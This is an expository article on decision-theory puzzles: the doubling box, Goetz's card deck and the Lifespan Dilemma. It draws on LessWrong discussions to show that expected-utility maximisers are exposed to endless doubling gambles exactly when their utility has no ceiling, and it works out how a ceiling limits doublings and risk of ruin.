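# Which human-like utility functions are exposed to doubling-box gambles

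## The doubling box and its gambling version

The doubling box is a thought experiment in decision theory, posed by Mestroyer, a user of the forum LessWrong, in a 2012 post called *The Doubling Box*. A sealed box holds a token worth one utilon, a unit of how strongly its owner prefers some outcomes to others. The contents double every day. The owner is immortal, has no other way to get utilons, and may open the box on any day. Opening it gives the owner the contents and permanently stops the doubling. An owner who never opens the box gets nothing.

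Opening the box yields 1 utilon on day 1, 2 on day 2, and 2<sup>n−1</sup> on day n, so by day 31 it yields a little over a billion. Waiting one more day always doubles the amount and has no downside, so there is no best day to open the box. But an owner who keeps waiting for this reason never opens it and gets zero, which is worse than opening it on any day.

One commenter under the post stripped out the time and the doubling and was left with a simpler request: name a whole number and receive that many utilons. There is no largest whole number, so there is no best answer, only an endless ladder of better ones. (Even prizes that creep up towards a limit can lack a best member in this way.)

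Philosophers knew the pattern well before 2012. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that John Pollock published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. The doubling box requires much more of its owner's preferences, because Pollock's wine only has to improve and might do so by less and less each year.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) cites the wine as similar to its own story about Donald Trump in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, with Purgatory forever afterwards. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. God repeats the offer every evening and he accepts every time, so he never takes his days in Heaven and spends eternity in Hell. The paper argues that when decisions come in an infinite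 series, making them one at a time can ruin an agent who would have done well by settling them all at once, and that the power to bind oneself can therefore be worth having. That power would also help the owner of the box. Someone who could commit on day 1 to opening it on day 1,000 would do very well, although committing to day 1,001 would have been better still.

Mestroyer's own solution relies on the owner's limits. A finite brain has finitely many states, and if the owner ever returns to an earlier one, he will repeat the same loop forever and never open the box. So he should wait as long as he can while still being sure to stop. Mestroyer compares this to the busy beaver problem in computer science, which asks how long a program of a given size can run and still halt. This gives each finite mind a best stopping time, but a strange one, because it depends on how high the owner can count,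 including with a notebook, and not on what he wants.

### Utility functions and gambles

When the story involves no chance, it hardly matters that the prize doubles in value, because the owner only has to prefer each day's prize to the one before. We need gambles to give meaning to the claim that one prize is worth *twice* as much as another.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected utility theory holds that an agent ought to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends) and lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges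 to it.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to having nothing, 10 to having $1 million and 12 to having $2 million. It already has $1 million and is offered a fair coin flip that would leave it with $2 million on heads and nothing on tails. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6, while keeping the million has a utility of 10, so the agent declines, even though the bet is even in dollars. Doubling the amount of a countable good, such as money, years of life or lives saved, need not double its utility. The agent would be indifferent to the flip if the prize had a utility of 20, but whether any sum of money is worth that much depends on the agent's utility function.

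According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, an agent's utility function is unique only after someone has chosen a unit and a zero for it, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Multiplying the three utilities above by 3 and adding 100 gives 100, 130 and 136. The flip's expected utility becomes 118, so the agent still keeps its million. But the ratios change. Two million dollars was worth 1.2 times as much as one million and is now worth about 1.05 times as much, so doubling an agent's utility has no definite meaning until the zero is fixed.

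The natural zero point for utility here is ruin, the outcome of losing the gamble or of never opening the box. With zero at ruin, a prize is worth twice what an agent holds if the agent would be indifferent between keeping what it holds and staking it all on a fair coin flip between the prize and ruin. The unit of utility no longer matters, because it cancels out of the ratio. Some people feel that death deserves a large negative number because the last moments would be so frightening. This convention also accounts for that fear. Zero is the value of the whole outcome, including the last moments, so a worse ruin puts everything else further above zero.

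Another of Mestroyer's commenters proposed a cleverer plan, in which the owner tosses a coin every day and opens the box on the first heads. The chance of opening on day n is 1/2<sup>n</sup> and the prize that day is 2<sup>n−1</sup>, so each day adds half a utilon to the expected utility. Over infinitely many days, the sum is infinite. Yet with probability one the coin eventually lands heads, and the owner gets a finite prize.

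The plan also does not settle when to stop. Tossing two coins each day and opening the box only when both land heads has infinite expected utility too, as does any plan with a fixed daily chance of opening that is above zero and no higher than a half. Ordinary expected utility theory therefore cannot rank these plans. One participant still preferred a 1% daily chance to a 50% one, and took this as a sign of not having a real-valued utility function. Another possible conclusion is that no one's utilities run high enough for the expected utility to be infinite.

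### The card game

Phil Goetz had posted a gambling version on the same forum in 2009. A very powerful being offers the player an infinite deck of cards. Half of the cards have a star, which doubles the player's utility for the rest of his life. One in ten has a skull, which kills him. The other four in ten do nothing. Goetz asked how many cards the player should draw.

With death at zero, the expected multiple from a single draw is

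0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4.

Drawing is thus worth 40% more than stopping. In general, if a star has probability p and a skull probability q, a draw multiplies the player's expected utility by 1 + p − q, which exceeds 1 whenever doubling is more likely than death. This multiple doesn't depend on the player's current utility, so a player who has just drawn ten stars has the same reason to draw again as he had at the start, even though he now has about a thousand times as much to lose.

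Since the draws are independent, the expected multiple after n draws is 1.4<sup>n</sup> and the chance of being alive is 0.9<sup>n</sup>.

| Draws | Chance of being alive | Expected multiple | Average multiple among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 | 83 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20 million | 3.9 billion |
| 100 | 0.003% | 410 trillion | 15 quintillion |

A player who plans on seven draws is more likely to die than to survive. With fifty planned draws, his chance of surviving is about 1 in 194, and the plan's enormous expected value comes entirely from the outcome in which he survives.

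Now suppose that he never stops. His chance of surviving n draws is 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 1% at the 44th card and below one in a million at the 132nd, and keeps shrinking towards zero. To survive forever he would have to survive every finite number of draws, so his chance of doing so is smaller than 0.9<sup>n</sup> for every n. That chance must therefore be zero, which means he dies with probability one.

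Goetz's wording would let the player draw a card every few years and enjoy himself in between, if a star improves the rest of his life. If he instead collects his winnings only when he leaves the table, the game has the same structure as the box. Stopping after n draws corresponds to opening the box on day n, and each such plan has a higher expected utility than the one before it. Drawing forever corresponds to never opening the box and has an expected utility of zero.

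Mestroyer's post recalls a chain of trades in which $1 buys a 50% chance of $2.01, which buys a 25% chance of $4.03, and so on. It presents the doubling box as the same paradox, with utilons in place of dollars and the uncertainty removed as unnecessary. Replacing dollars with utilons matters because nobody has to value $2.01 twice as much as $1. The same question of how much a larger payoff is worth arises in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a related puzzle that offers years of life.

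The claim that the uncertainty is unnecessary is more doubtful. It holds if the aim is only to show that no stopping point is best. But an owner who opens the box on day 50 has 2<sup>49</sup> utilons for certain, and hardly anyone would call him foolish, whereas a player who plans on fifty cards will almost certainly die. Many people would refuse that plan for reasons that have nothing to do with infinity. By expected utility, they are wrong to refuse if some available outcome really is worth twice as much to them at each doubling. Otherwise, nobody could offer them the game described in the table above.

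### Whether the offer exists

People can mean two things when they say that an agent is exposed to these gambles. They may mean that the offer is possible, because the agent's preferences contain a prize worth twice what it has, another worth twice that, and so on without end. Or they may mean that the agent, given such an offer, would wait forever or gamble until ruin. Whether anyone can make the offer depends only on the agent's utility function, but the agent's response depends on how it decides, for instance on whether it can bind itself in advance or whether it maximises expected utility at all. From here on, "exposed" has only the first meaning. A utility function is *exposed* if some sequence of prizes, each worth at least twice the last, goes on without end, and *immune* if every such sequence ends.

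The discussion under Mestroyer's post shows the difference between the two meanings. One reader suggested a utility function that has a ceiling (a number that no outcome's utility exceeds) and gives less weight to later prizes. Another agreed that nobody could confront such an agent with a doubling box, and said the same was true of "most utility functions that approximate human preferences". But the second reader considered this a refusal to engage with the example, not a response to it.

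That is a fair complaint about the puzzle. Someone who wants to know what an agent with endless doublings should do can't learn it from agents without them. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly object to escaping such puzzles by requiring rational agents to have utility functions with upper bounds, which they call a "craven line of retreat". But they object to the bound as a requirement on every rational agent, and an agent's utility may be bounded simply because of what it cares about. The reader's remark about human preferences was a factual claim of this sort, though the reader gave no evidence for it.

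Which utility functions allow an endless sequence of prizes, each worth at least twice as much as the one before? Do human preferences allow such a sequence, either as people's choices reveal them or as people would endorse them after careful thought?

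## What an offer to double someone's utility presupposes

An offer to double someone's utility is odder than an offer to double their money, because what counts as double the utility depends on which gambles they would accept. They can understand the money offer before deciding whether to take it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's choices among gambles obey a few axioms, the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected value of some utility function. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post that explains the theorem, also discusses why anyone should want to obey the axioms. It cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, that violating one of them can turn a person into a money pump, someone who keeps paying for trades that lead back to where he started. The utility function in this theory is derived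 from the agent's choices, and the theorem doesn't make its numbers a measure of pleasure or of anything else the agent could feel.

### Reading a doubling off someone's choices

A fair coin flip between a prize and ruin shows whether the prize is worth twice what someone has, and other odds measure other ratios. Take a woman with a comfortable life and a prize that she would like better. Offer her a gamble that yields the prize with probability p and ruin otherwise, and lower p from 1 until she no longer minds whether she gambles or keeps what she has. With ruin at zero, at that point

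p × U(prize) = U(present life), and therefore U(prize) / U(present life) = 1/p.

If she becomes indifferent at p = 0.8, the prize is worth 1.25 times her present life to her.

If we offer her a 60% chance of a prize worth twice her present life and a 40% chance of ruin, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times her present life, so she prefers it. This preference follows from the meaning of "double", and the same holds for any chance of the prize above a half. Goetz's deck offers even better odds, since blank cards change nothing and stars outnumber skulls five to one.

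Longer runs of doublings require her to accept much longer odds. Suppose B is worth twice as much to her as A, and C twice as much as B. She is then indifferent between A and an even chance of B, and between B and an even chance of C. By the axiom of independence, replacing one outcome of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as it was. She can therefore replace B in the first gamble with an even chance of C, which leaves her indifferent between A and a one-in-four chance of C. After ten doublings, she would trade everything she has for one chance in 1,024 of the tenth prize.

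Wei Dai, commenting on Goetz's post, used this condition to estimate how many cards he would draw. He guessed no more than ten, because he couldn't imagine a prize that would make him prefer a 99.9% chance of death to his life as it was. (He seems to have counted every card as a star.) But he allowed that Omega, the forum's usual name for the powerful and trustworthy being in such stories, might have a better imagination or understand his preferences better than he did.

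Yudkowsky suggested a prize in which Omega would heal all the rest of reality, preventing unbearable suffering and letting every other sentient being live and grow forever, and only the person who took the deal would die. Yudkowsky would take a 0.1% chance of that over the status quo without hesitating. Wei Dai was pretty sure he himself would not. If dying and leaving the world unhealed has zero utility, the prize was worth more than a thousand times as much as the status quo to Yudkowsky and less than that to Wei Dai. Neither had made an arithmetic mistake, and no further facts about the prize would settle whose number was right.

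The offer also has to specify what doubles. Another commenter noticed that if a star leaves the player with exactly twice his expected utility, a second draw can't be profitable, because his expected utility after the first star should already account for whatever he does next. Suppose he starts at 1 and Omega promises him 2 if he draws a star. After that star, another draw is worth 1.4 × 2 = 2.8. If he is free to take it, his position is worth at least 2.8, so the promise of exactly 2 was false. The commenter fixed this by having Omega promise *at least* twice the utility. It also works to define each promised amount as what the player would have if he stopped there, as in the doubling box.

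With death as the zero point, a player who would rather be dead than go on as he is has negative utility, and doubling it would make his life worse. Another participant said he valued his own death at minus infinity, so he would never draw a card. He added that he rounded tiny probabilities down to zero, which let him go outside despite the risk of meteors. Without that rounding, he would accept no risk of death, so there would be no p at which he was indifferent and the ratio 1/p would be undefined. Such preferences violate the axiom of continuity, which requires that any outcome ranked between two others be exactly as good as some gamble between those two.

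### People who could never get the offer

Two commenters under Goetz's post debated how defining utility by choices affects the card game. One argued that "I'll double your utility" is a roundabout way for Omega to say that it will do something good enough to make you accept. Omega is truthful and can deliver, so if it says that a star doubles your utility, there must be some outcome for which you would risk your present one at even odds. You must then want to draw at Goetz's better odds. But a person can have consistent preferences that contain no such outcome, and Omega would never make this claim to her. The story therefore excludes her, though its wording doesn't show this.

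Some people may value no possible outcome at twice their present life. One participant couldn't think of any X for which he would prefer a gamble with the odds of a single draw, a 50% chance of X, a 10% chance of immediate death and a 40% chance of business as usual, over the certainty of business as usual. If his present life has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the gamble is worth 0.5 × U(X) + 0.4, which exceeds 1 only when U(X) exceeds 1.2. If he was right about himself, no prize was worth more than 1.2 times the life he already had, so Omega could not honestly have offered him even the first card, which promises to double his utility.

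The offer also can't be made to someone whose choices violate the axioms, because he has no utility function for Omega to double. The prize therefore exists only for expected-utility maximisers. Asking whether they should draw is asking whether people who should maximise expected utility should maximise expected utility. The commenter thought that the answer was obviously yes and that nobody could learn anything from it.

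His opponent wanted to use the story to test expected-utility maximisation. People often don't know what they prefer and have to work it out, and expected-utility maximisation is one method they might adopt after doing so. It requires a set of probabilities and a utility function. The opponent claimed that, whichever ones a person uses, maximising expected utility means drawing a card when Omega offers a doubling at these odds. So if someone thinks it over carefully and still judges that drawing is wrong, the method can't represent her preferences.

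The first commenter replied that Omega's offer already contains the judgement the person was meant to make herself. If the prize doubles her utility, her considered preference is to draw, so if she would rather refuse after considering it, Omega has told her something false. The opponent answered that he did not need to define utility, which was only a setting of the tool. But the word also appears in Omega's offer, where it has to refer to something.

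Given Goetz's wording, the first commenter is right. An expected utility maximizer does not draw under every utility function, because under some of them no outcome has twice the agent's present utility, so the offer cannot be made. A woman who would refuse every concrete gamble of this sort that anyone could describe to her is not a counterexample to expected utility theory, since she may have a utility function of that kind.

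The opponent's test does work if Omega describes the prizes in ordinary words, without mentioning utility. Suppose a woman would give up A for a 60% chance of B, with ruin otherwise, then B for a 60% chance of C, and so on for ten steps. If she chooses by expected utility, she must also be willing to give up A for a 0.6% chance of the tenth prize, whatever her utility function. If she accepts every step on reflection and still refuses the combined gamble, no utility function fits her choices. A refusal of Goetz's original offer is much less informative, because it could come from someone for whom no prize is good enough or from someone who doesn't choose by expected utility at all.

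He was also right that people have to work out what they prefer. The first commenter agreed that "maximise expected utility" is not very useful advice, because a person who doesn't know his preferences doesn't know his utility function either. If a trustworthy Omega told a reluctant player that a star would double his utility, the player would learn that on reflection he would risk everything for some outcome, and he could sensibly ask what it was.

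### Why the offer seems to be for everyone

Most commenters on Goetz's post discussed the deck as if Omega might deal to any of them, probably because "double your utility" sounds like doubling something familiar, such as pleasure, money or years of life. Omega can offer those things to anyone, who can then accept or refuse.

In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Omega makes its offers in years of life. At the start, the player has an 80% chance of a life lasting 10^(10^10) years. For a penny, Omega will lengthen the promised life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years but lower the chance of getting it to 79.99992%. This cuts the chance of success by one part in a million, so, leaving the penny aside, the trade is good only for someone who values the longer life at more than about 1.000001 times the shorter one. Omega could make the offer even to someone who doesn't value the longer life that much, because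 it promises a number of years and makes no claim about what they are worth to her.

The same is true of pleasure. Suppose a man's utility for h units of pleasure is h/(h + 1), which one of Goetz's commenters gave as an example of a well-behaved utility function that never reaches 1. He has one unit, and death would leave him with none. Omega offers him Goetz's deck, except that each star doubles his *pleasure*.

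| Pleasure he has now | Utility if he stops | Expected utility of one more draw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | Draw |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | Either |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.764 | Stop |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.826 | Stop |

He maximises expected utility throughout, and he stops drawing after one or two stars. But Omega could never have offered to double his *utility*, even at the start, because it was already 0.5 and no amount of pleasure would bring it to 1. If he confuses the two offers, he will believe that he has played Goetz's game and found a rational way out of it.

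Yudkowsky thought that this kind of confusion explained the whole debate. In his view, people hear "X utilons" and treat the utilons like dollars, as if each additional one mattered less than the last. Someone in the thread claimed that experimental subjects nearly always do this, even when instructed not to, but cited no experiment. Treating utilons this way is a mistake. A person's utility function already accounts for diminishing returns on money or pleasure, so applying them again to utilons counts them twice.

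But some participants who balked had not made that mistake. Wei Dai asked himself what he would accept at a 0.1% chance and could think of nothing. Another reader correctly translated a doubling into a 50% risk of death, imagined the best life he could have, and found that he wouldn't take the bet even once, at least if only his own life counted. Both understood the offer but doubted that Omega had anything to give them that would double their utility.

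The axioms of utility maximisation don't require an agent's utility to rise without limit, so one participant was wrong to object that anyone who denies that utility can go so high is rejecting utility maximisation by another route. The mistake is understandable. When the prizes are restated in utilons, a person can no longer refuse the offer on the grounds that a second million dollars matters less to her than the first, so the paradox seems to apply to everybody. But she still has diminishing returns, and they may mean that nobody can offer to double her utility.

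### Declining the puzzle

The same measurement applies to the contents of Mestroyer's box. By day 31 the box must hold something so good that the owner would swap the day-1 token for roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Each later day requires a prize so good that the owner would accept an even smaller chance of it.

In 2012, a forum user called wedrifid doubted that most human-like preferences could allow for such prizes, and added that saying so does not solve the puzzle.

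If no prize is good enough by someone's preferences to double her utility, nobody can truthfully offer her the next round. That follows from the meaning of "double", but it doesn't show whether most human preferences are like that. The thread under Goetz's post is poor evidence on that question, since it consists of a few forum users reporting what they could and couldn't imagine, and they disagreed.

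Convenience alone doesn't justify a ceiling on utility, either. In *All of conchis's Comments + Replies*, conchis made this point to someone whose proposed ethical theory used a bounded measure of life satisfaction, partly because expected values may not exist without a bound. conchis accepted the technical reasons but wanted a substantive argument that a bound makes sense, or is at least morally acceptable.

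The theory's proposer replied with a definition of satisfaction that guarantees a bound. The agent's worst scenario gets 0 and its best gets 1. Any other scenario gets the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between that scenario and a gamble with probability p of the best scenario and 1 − p of the worst. To conchis, this felt more like a rescaling of some underlying measure than a plausible definition of satisfaction.

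The definition adds a best outcome to the earlier measuring procedure, which assumes that a best outcome exists, the point in dispute. If the utility of a woman's prizes keeps doubling, she has no best outcome to label 1. Compressing the endless series to fit below 1 would change the ratios between the prizes' utilities, and the new numbers would no longer describe the gambles she accepts.

wedrifid's other point, that the doubt leaves the puzzle unsolved, holds whatever humans want. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist, and values each one as much as the last, is exposed. Given a doubling box full of paperclips, it would still have to pick a day.

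## How a ceiling on utility limits the gambling

One participant in the discussion of Goetz's card game thought the puzzle had only two cases if Omega can bring about any possible state of the world. Either Omega eventually runs out of things that would tempt the player to draw another card, which means her utility function has a ceiling, or it never runs out, which means her utility function has no ceiling.

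When ruin has zero utility, any agent that maximises expected utility is exposed to doubling-box gambles if and only if its utility function has no ceiling.

### The proof

An agent's utility has no ceiling if there is an endless sequence of prizes, each worth at least twice as much to the agent as the last. The first prize is better than ruin, so its utility is some positive number a. The prize after n doublings is worth at least 2<sup>n</sup>a, which exceeds any given number once n is large enough.

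Conversely, if an agent's utility function has no ceiling, the agent is exposed. Twice the utility of any prize Omega offers is not a ceiling, so there is always another prize worth at least twice as much.

The prizes in Mestroyer's box must double exactly, but the available outcomes may not be spaced that way. Suppose the only outcomes better than ruin are worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. None of them is worth 2, but a 20% chance of the outcome worth 10, with ruin otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A 40% chance of the same outcome is worth 4, and an 80% chance is worth 8. To reach 16, Omega can offer a 16% chance of the outcome worth 100. In general, if X is an outcome worth at least 2<sup>n</sup>, Omega can offer X with probability 2<sup>n</sup>/U(X) and ruin otherwise, which is worth exactly 2<sup>n</sup>.

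On some days the box then holds a lottery ticket, so its owner may open it and end up with nothing. This makes no difference to someone who chooses by expected utility, because she would be indifferent between the ticket and a certain outcome with the same expected utility.

Only the ceiling on utility matters here. An agent can be immune even if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can get, because outcomes worse than ruin are never prizes. The agent doesn't have to be able to reach the ceiling either. The man whose utility for h units of pleasure is h/(h + 1) always gains utility from more pleasure, but once his utility passes 0.5, no outcome is worth twice what he has.

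### Counting the doublings

Let s be the utility of an agent's present position and B its lowest ceiling, both measured from ruin. After k doublings the agent would hold 2<sup>k</sup>s. This can't exceed B, so

k ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(B/s).

The number of available doublings is this logarithm rounded down. (If B/s is exactly a power of two, the last doubling also requires an outcome that actually reaches B.)

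At s/B = 0.6, the agent can't double at all, because one doubling would take it to 1.2 times the ceiling. At 0.1, it can double three times, to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8 of the ceiling. At 0.001, it can double nine times, reaching 0.512, but a tenth doubling would take it over the ceiling, to 1.024.

One of Goetz's commenters pointed out that Omega can't double someone's utility even once if he values his present life above the midpoint between dying immediately and the best possible outcome. If death has utility zero and the best outcome has utility B, the midpoint is B/2, and doubling anything above that gives more than B. Someone who would refuse to stake his life on a fair coin toss for the best possible outcome is in this position, so Omega can't honestly offer him even one card.

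This is also the commenter to whom no prize seemed worth more than 1.2 times his present life. If he was right, his s/B was at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83, well above the midpoint.

The number of doublings available depends on what the player stands to lose. Suppose that, with death at zero, a woman's present life is worth 10 and her ceiling is 100. She has room for three doublings. Now Omega replaces death on the skull cards with a torture that she ranks at −100. Measured from the torture, her present life is worth 110 and her ceiling is 200, so s/B is 0.55 and she has no room for even one doubling. Her preferences haven't changed, but losing is now so much worse that her present life is more than halfway from the torture to her ceiling.

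Yudkowsky said that he would take a 0.1% chance of Omega healing all the rest of reality over the status quo, which puts him very far below the midpoint. The prize was worth at least a thousand times the status quo to him, and no prize is worth more than B, so his s/B is at most 0.001 and he has at least nine doublings available. His lack of hesitation suggests that his s/B is even lower. He noted a problem with the example, since healing all of space forever might be *infinitely* better than any improvement to his own life, but said he would still accept if Omega made the prize somewhat smaller to avoid this.

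Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show that his utility has no ceiling. Wei Dai asked him what new prize Omega could offer someone who had already won that one, and whether Yudkowsky is exposed depends on whether Omega could always offer a better prize. Accepting a long shot only shows that the ceiling, if there is one, is at least a certain height. Refusing a gamble shows even less, because the person might accept the same odds for a better prize. She can conclude that her ceiling is low only if she knows she would refuse *every* prize at those odds.

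Wei Dai's answers suggest he is somewhere between the two. He would refuse the 0.1% chance, but said he would accept a 60% chance of death to heal the rest of reality. If dying also meant that the healing didn't happen, the prize was worth at least 2.5 times his status quo, so his s/B is at most 0.4. If he was right that nothing could tempt him at a 0.1% chance, his s/B is at least 0.001. He would then have room for between one and nine doublings.

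The reader who wouldn't risk a coin toss for the best life he could imagine, which included a volcano lair, gave a different estimate if his preferences about other people also counted. He then expected to have cured cancer by the tenth draw, and thought his intuition would fail him again only after about seventy draws, when everyone else in the world should have a volcano lair too. A player who survives seventy draws has about 39 stars on average, so if the joke is taken literally, the reader's present position is worth less than a five-hundred-billionth of the best he could imagine. A person whose own life is already more than half as good as the best he can imagine can therefore still have room for dozens of doublings when the rest of the world counts too.

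### A limit on total risk

A ceiling also limits how much risk of ruin an agent will accept over the whole game.

Consider any plan for playing, by which I mean any rule for which gambles to take and when to stop.

 
Let p be the chance that the agent avoids ruin under the plan. If it does, it ends up with at most B, and if it doesn't, it gets zero. The plan's expected utility is therefore at most pB. The agent will accept the plan over staying where it is only if this expected utility is at least s, so

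pB ≥ s, and therefore p ≥ s/B.

This result doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Someone whose utility is at 60% of its ceiling will refuse any plan with more than a 40% chance of ruin, whether it consists of one coin toss or a billion.

One participant in Goetz's thread, who changed his mind repeatedly, worried that an agent with a ceiling on its utility might still be ruined by taking gambles one at a time. He suspected there could be an endless series of bets, each worth taking, in which the winnings approached the ceiling while the chance of surviving them all shrank to zero.

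A reply showed that there couldn't. Suppose an agent starts with v<sub>0</sub> = s, and the first bet offers a chance p<sub>1</sub> of moving up to v<sub>1</sub>, the second a chance p<sub>2</sub> of moving up to v<sub>2</sub>, and so on, with ruin otherwise. The agent accepts the first bet only if p<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>0</sub>, which means that p<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>0</sub>/v<sub>1</sub>. The same holds for each later bet. Multiplying the chances together gives

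p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub> ≥ (v<sub>0</sub>/v<sub>1</sub>) × (v<sub>1</sub>/v<sub>2</sub>) × … × (v<sub>n−1</sub>/v<sub>n</sub>) = s/v<sub>n</sub> ≥ s/B.

The chance of survival can shrink only by as large a factor as the agent's utility grows, and under a ceiling that factor is at most B/s. (The reply printed the final fraction upside down, but the derivation was sound.)

This rules out near-certain ruin through losing, at least for an agent that starts fairly close to its ceiling. But a player who collects her winnings only when she leaves could still get nothing by never leaving, if Omega could keep offering ever smaller improvements forever.

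Goetz's deck illustrates how the two limits work together. If each star doubles the player's utility, she keeps drawing until no doublings are left. Stars outnumber skulls five to one, so her chance of collecting k stars before a skull is (5/6)<sup>k</sup>.

| s/B at the start | Doublings available | Chance of surviving Goetz's deck | Lowest chance of survival she would accept in any game |
|---|---|---|---|
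| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 58% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 19% | 0.1% |
| One trillionth | 39 | 0.08% | One in a trillion |

The deck's odds are much better than the player requires, so she runs out of doublings long before her risk reaches the limit. She also becomes more cautious as she wins. After three stars, a player who started at 0.1 has a utility of 0.8, and no prize would make her accept more than a 20% chance of ruin.

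The player in the last row is immune because her doublings run out, but she will almost certainly die in Goetz's game, and by her own preferences she is right to play. One commenter acknowledged that an agent with a ceiling may still keep betting until it has a very low chance of a nearly perfect outcome, and that this bothers some people. In practice, a ceiling protects an agent less the further below it the agent starts.

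### The Lifespan Dilemma

Every draw from Goetz's deck carries an obvious risk. In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), the risk at each step is so small that refusing seems perverse.

The puzzle began with Wei Dai's argument against utility functions without a ceiling. If an agent's utility rises without limit as its life gets longer, it must be willing to trade an 80% chance of a very long life for an extremely small chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky noticed that Omega could split this trade into a long series of smaller trades, each of which looks favorable. Anyone who accepts every smaller trade but rejects the overall trade has inconsistent preferences.

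The series begins with the one-penny trade described earlier, and the later trades are free. Each one replaces the promised lifespan of L years with one of 10<sup>L</sup> years and multiplies the chance of getting it, which starts at 80%, by 0.999999. A player who doesn't get the promised lifespan dies within the hour. After a thousand trades, the chance of survival is 79.92%. After a million it is 29%, and after about 2.3 billion it is 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>. By then the promised lifespan is a tower of exponents, 10^(10^(10^…)), with 2,302,360,800 layers.

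Omega then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. A player who pays has spent two cents and is back where he started. To avoid this, he must either keep his one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> or refuse one of the earlier trades. It is hard to see which one he should refuse, since each offers an exponentially longer life in exchange for giving up a millionth of his chance of survival. Yudkowsky said the dilemma confused him and that his intuitions became stranger the more he questioned them.

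An agent with a ceiling can't go on finding each new lifespan worth the required 1.000001 times the last. Suppose the *first* lifespan is already worth half the ceiling. The lifespans after it can be worth at most twice as much, so the agent can accept n trades only if 1.000001<sup>n</sup> ≤ 2, which gives

n ≤ ln 2 / ln 1.000001 ≈ 693,000.

By then its chance of survival has fallen from 80% to 40%. The limit on total risk gives the same figure, because the starting gamble was worth 0.8 × 0.5B = 0.4B. If the starting gamble is instead worth half the ceiling, the first lifespan must be worth 0.625B, and the agent stops after at most 470,000 trades, with at least a 50% chance of survival.

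These are upper limits. The agent reaches them only if each new lifespan is just barely worth the extra risk, and it may stop far sooner. Suppose the first lifespan is worth half the ceiling B and each new one closes half the remaining gap, so the next are worth 0.75B, 0.875B and so on. An agent with these values accepts 18 trades and refuses the nineteenth, when its chance of survival is still above 79.998%.

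Yudkowsky's Omega then offers a second series of trades, starting from an 80% chance of living for a number of years written as a tower of ten tens. Each trade replaces a lifespan of L years with a tower of L tens and cuts the chance of survival by only one part in ten billion. If the first of these lifespans is worth half the ceiling, the smaller cuts allow up to 6.9 billion trades, but the chance of survival still can't fall below 40%. Omega later promises even faster-growing lifespans and even smaller cuts, which can allow more trades but don't lower the 40% limit.

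A utility function that grows very slowly but has no ceiling doesn't give the same protection. One commenter proposed matching the utility function to whatever function Omega uses to produce its large numbers. Suppose a lifespan written as a tower of n tens has a utility of n. The agent then eventually refuses Yudkowsky's first series of trades. Adding a layer to the tower multiplies its utility by (n + 1)/n. Once the tower has about a million layers and the chance of survival is 29%, that gain no longer makes up for a further drop in that chance.

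But Omega can respond by doubling the height of the tower at each trade. Each trade then doubles the agent's utility and reduces its chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, so the agent keeps accepting even after that chance falls below 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Wei Dai made this point in reply to someone who suggested an even slower-growing function. He said Omega might have to offer lifespans longer than any computer program could calculate, but the agent would still accept the trades as long as its utility had no ceiling.

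steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short reference entry on LessWrong, conclude that rejecting the dilemma seems to require either a utility function with a ceiling or giving up expected utility maximisation. That is correct if Omega can choose the lifespans freely. For one fixed series of trades, slow enough growth will do.

A later version removes the long series of decisions. *puzzles for some*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tomi Francis's summary. A person with one year left to live can swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 chance of giving her ten years, which otherwise kills her immediately. Two tickets give her a 0.999<sup>2</sup> chance of a hundred years, and so on. If she values every year equally, each extra ticket multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, so no number of tickets is best. If her utility has a ceiling and her remaining year is worth half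 of it, she will take at most 692 tickets. If the year is worth a thousandth of the ceiling, she might take as many as 6,904, which would leave her with about a 0.1% chance of survival.

People may also stop for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected to stop when the chance of survival reached around 79%, after roughly 12,600 trades, because going from a one-in-five to a one-in-four chance of dying soon seemed huge. An expected utility maximiser wouldn't stop for this reason, because each trade multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor, so whether to take it depends only on the lifespans before and after the trade. An agent with a ceiling would stop at the same lifespan whether the game started with an 80% or a 40% chance of survival.

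Another participant suggested that people can't feel the difference between the lifespans, and at first can't feel the change in the odds either, so they keep gambling until the drop from 80% becomes noticeable. Someone who stops for that reason doesn't have a utility function that explains the choice. But a different defence of stopping in the same discussion does describe a ceiling. Its proponent said that past some point, no increase in the payoff would make him accept any further risk, however small.

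## Doubling money, years or lives under diminishing returns

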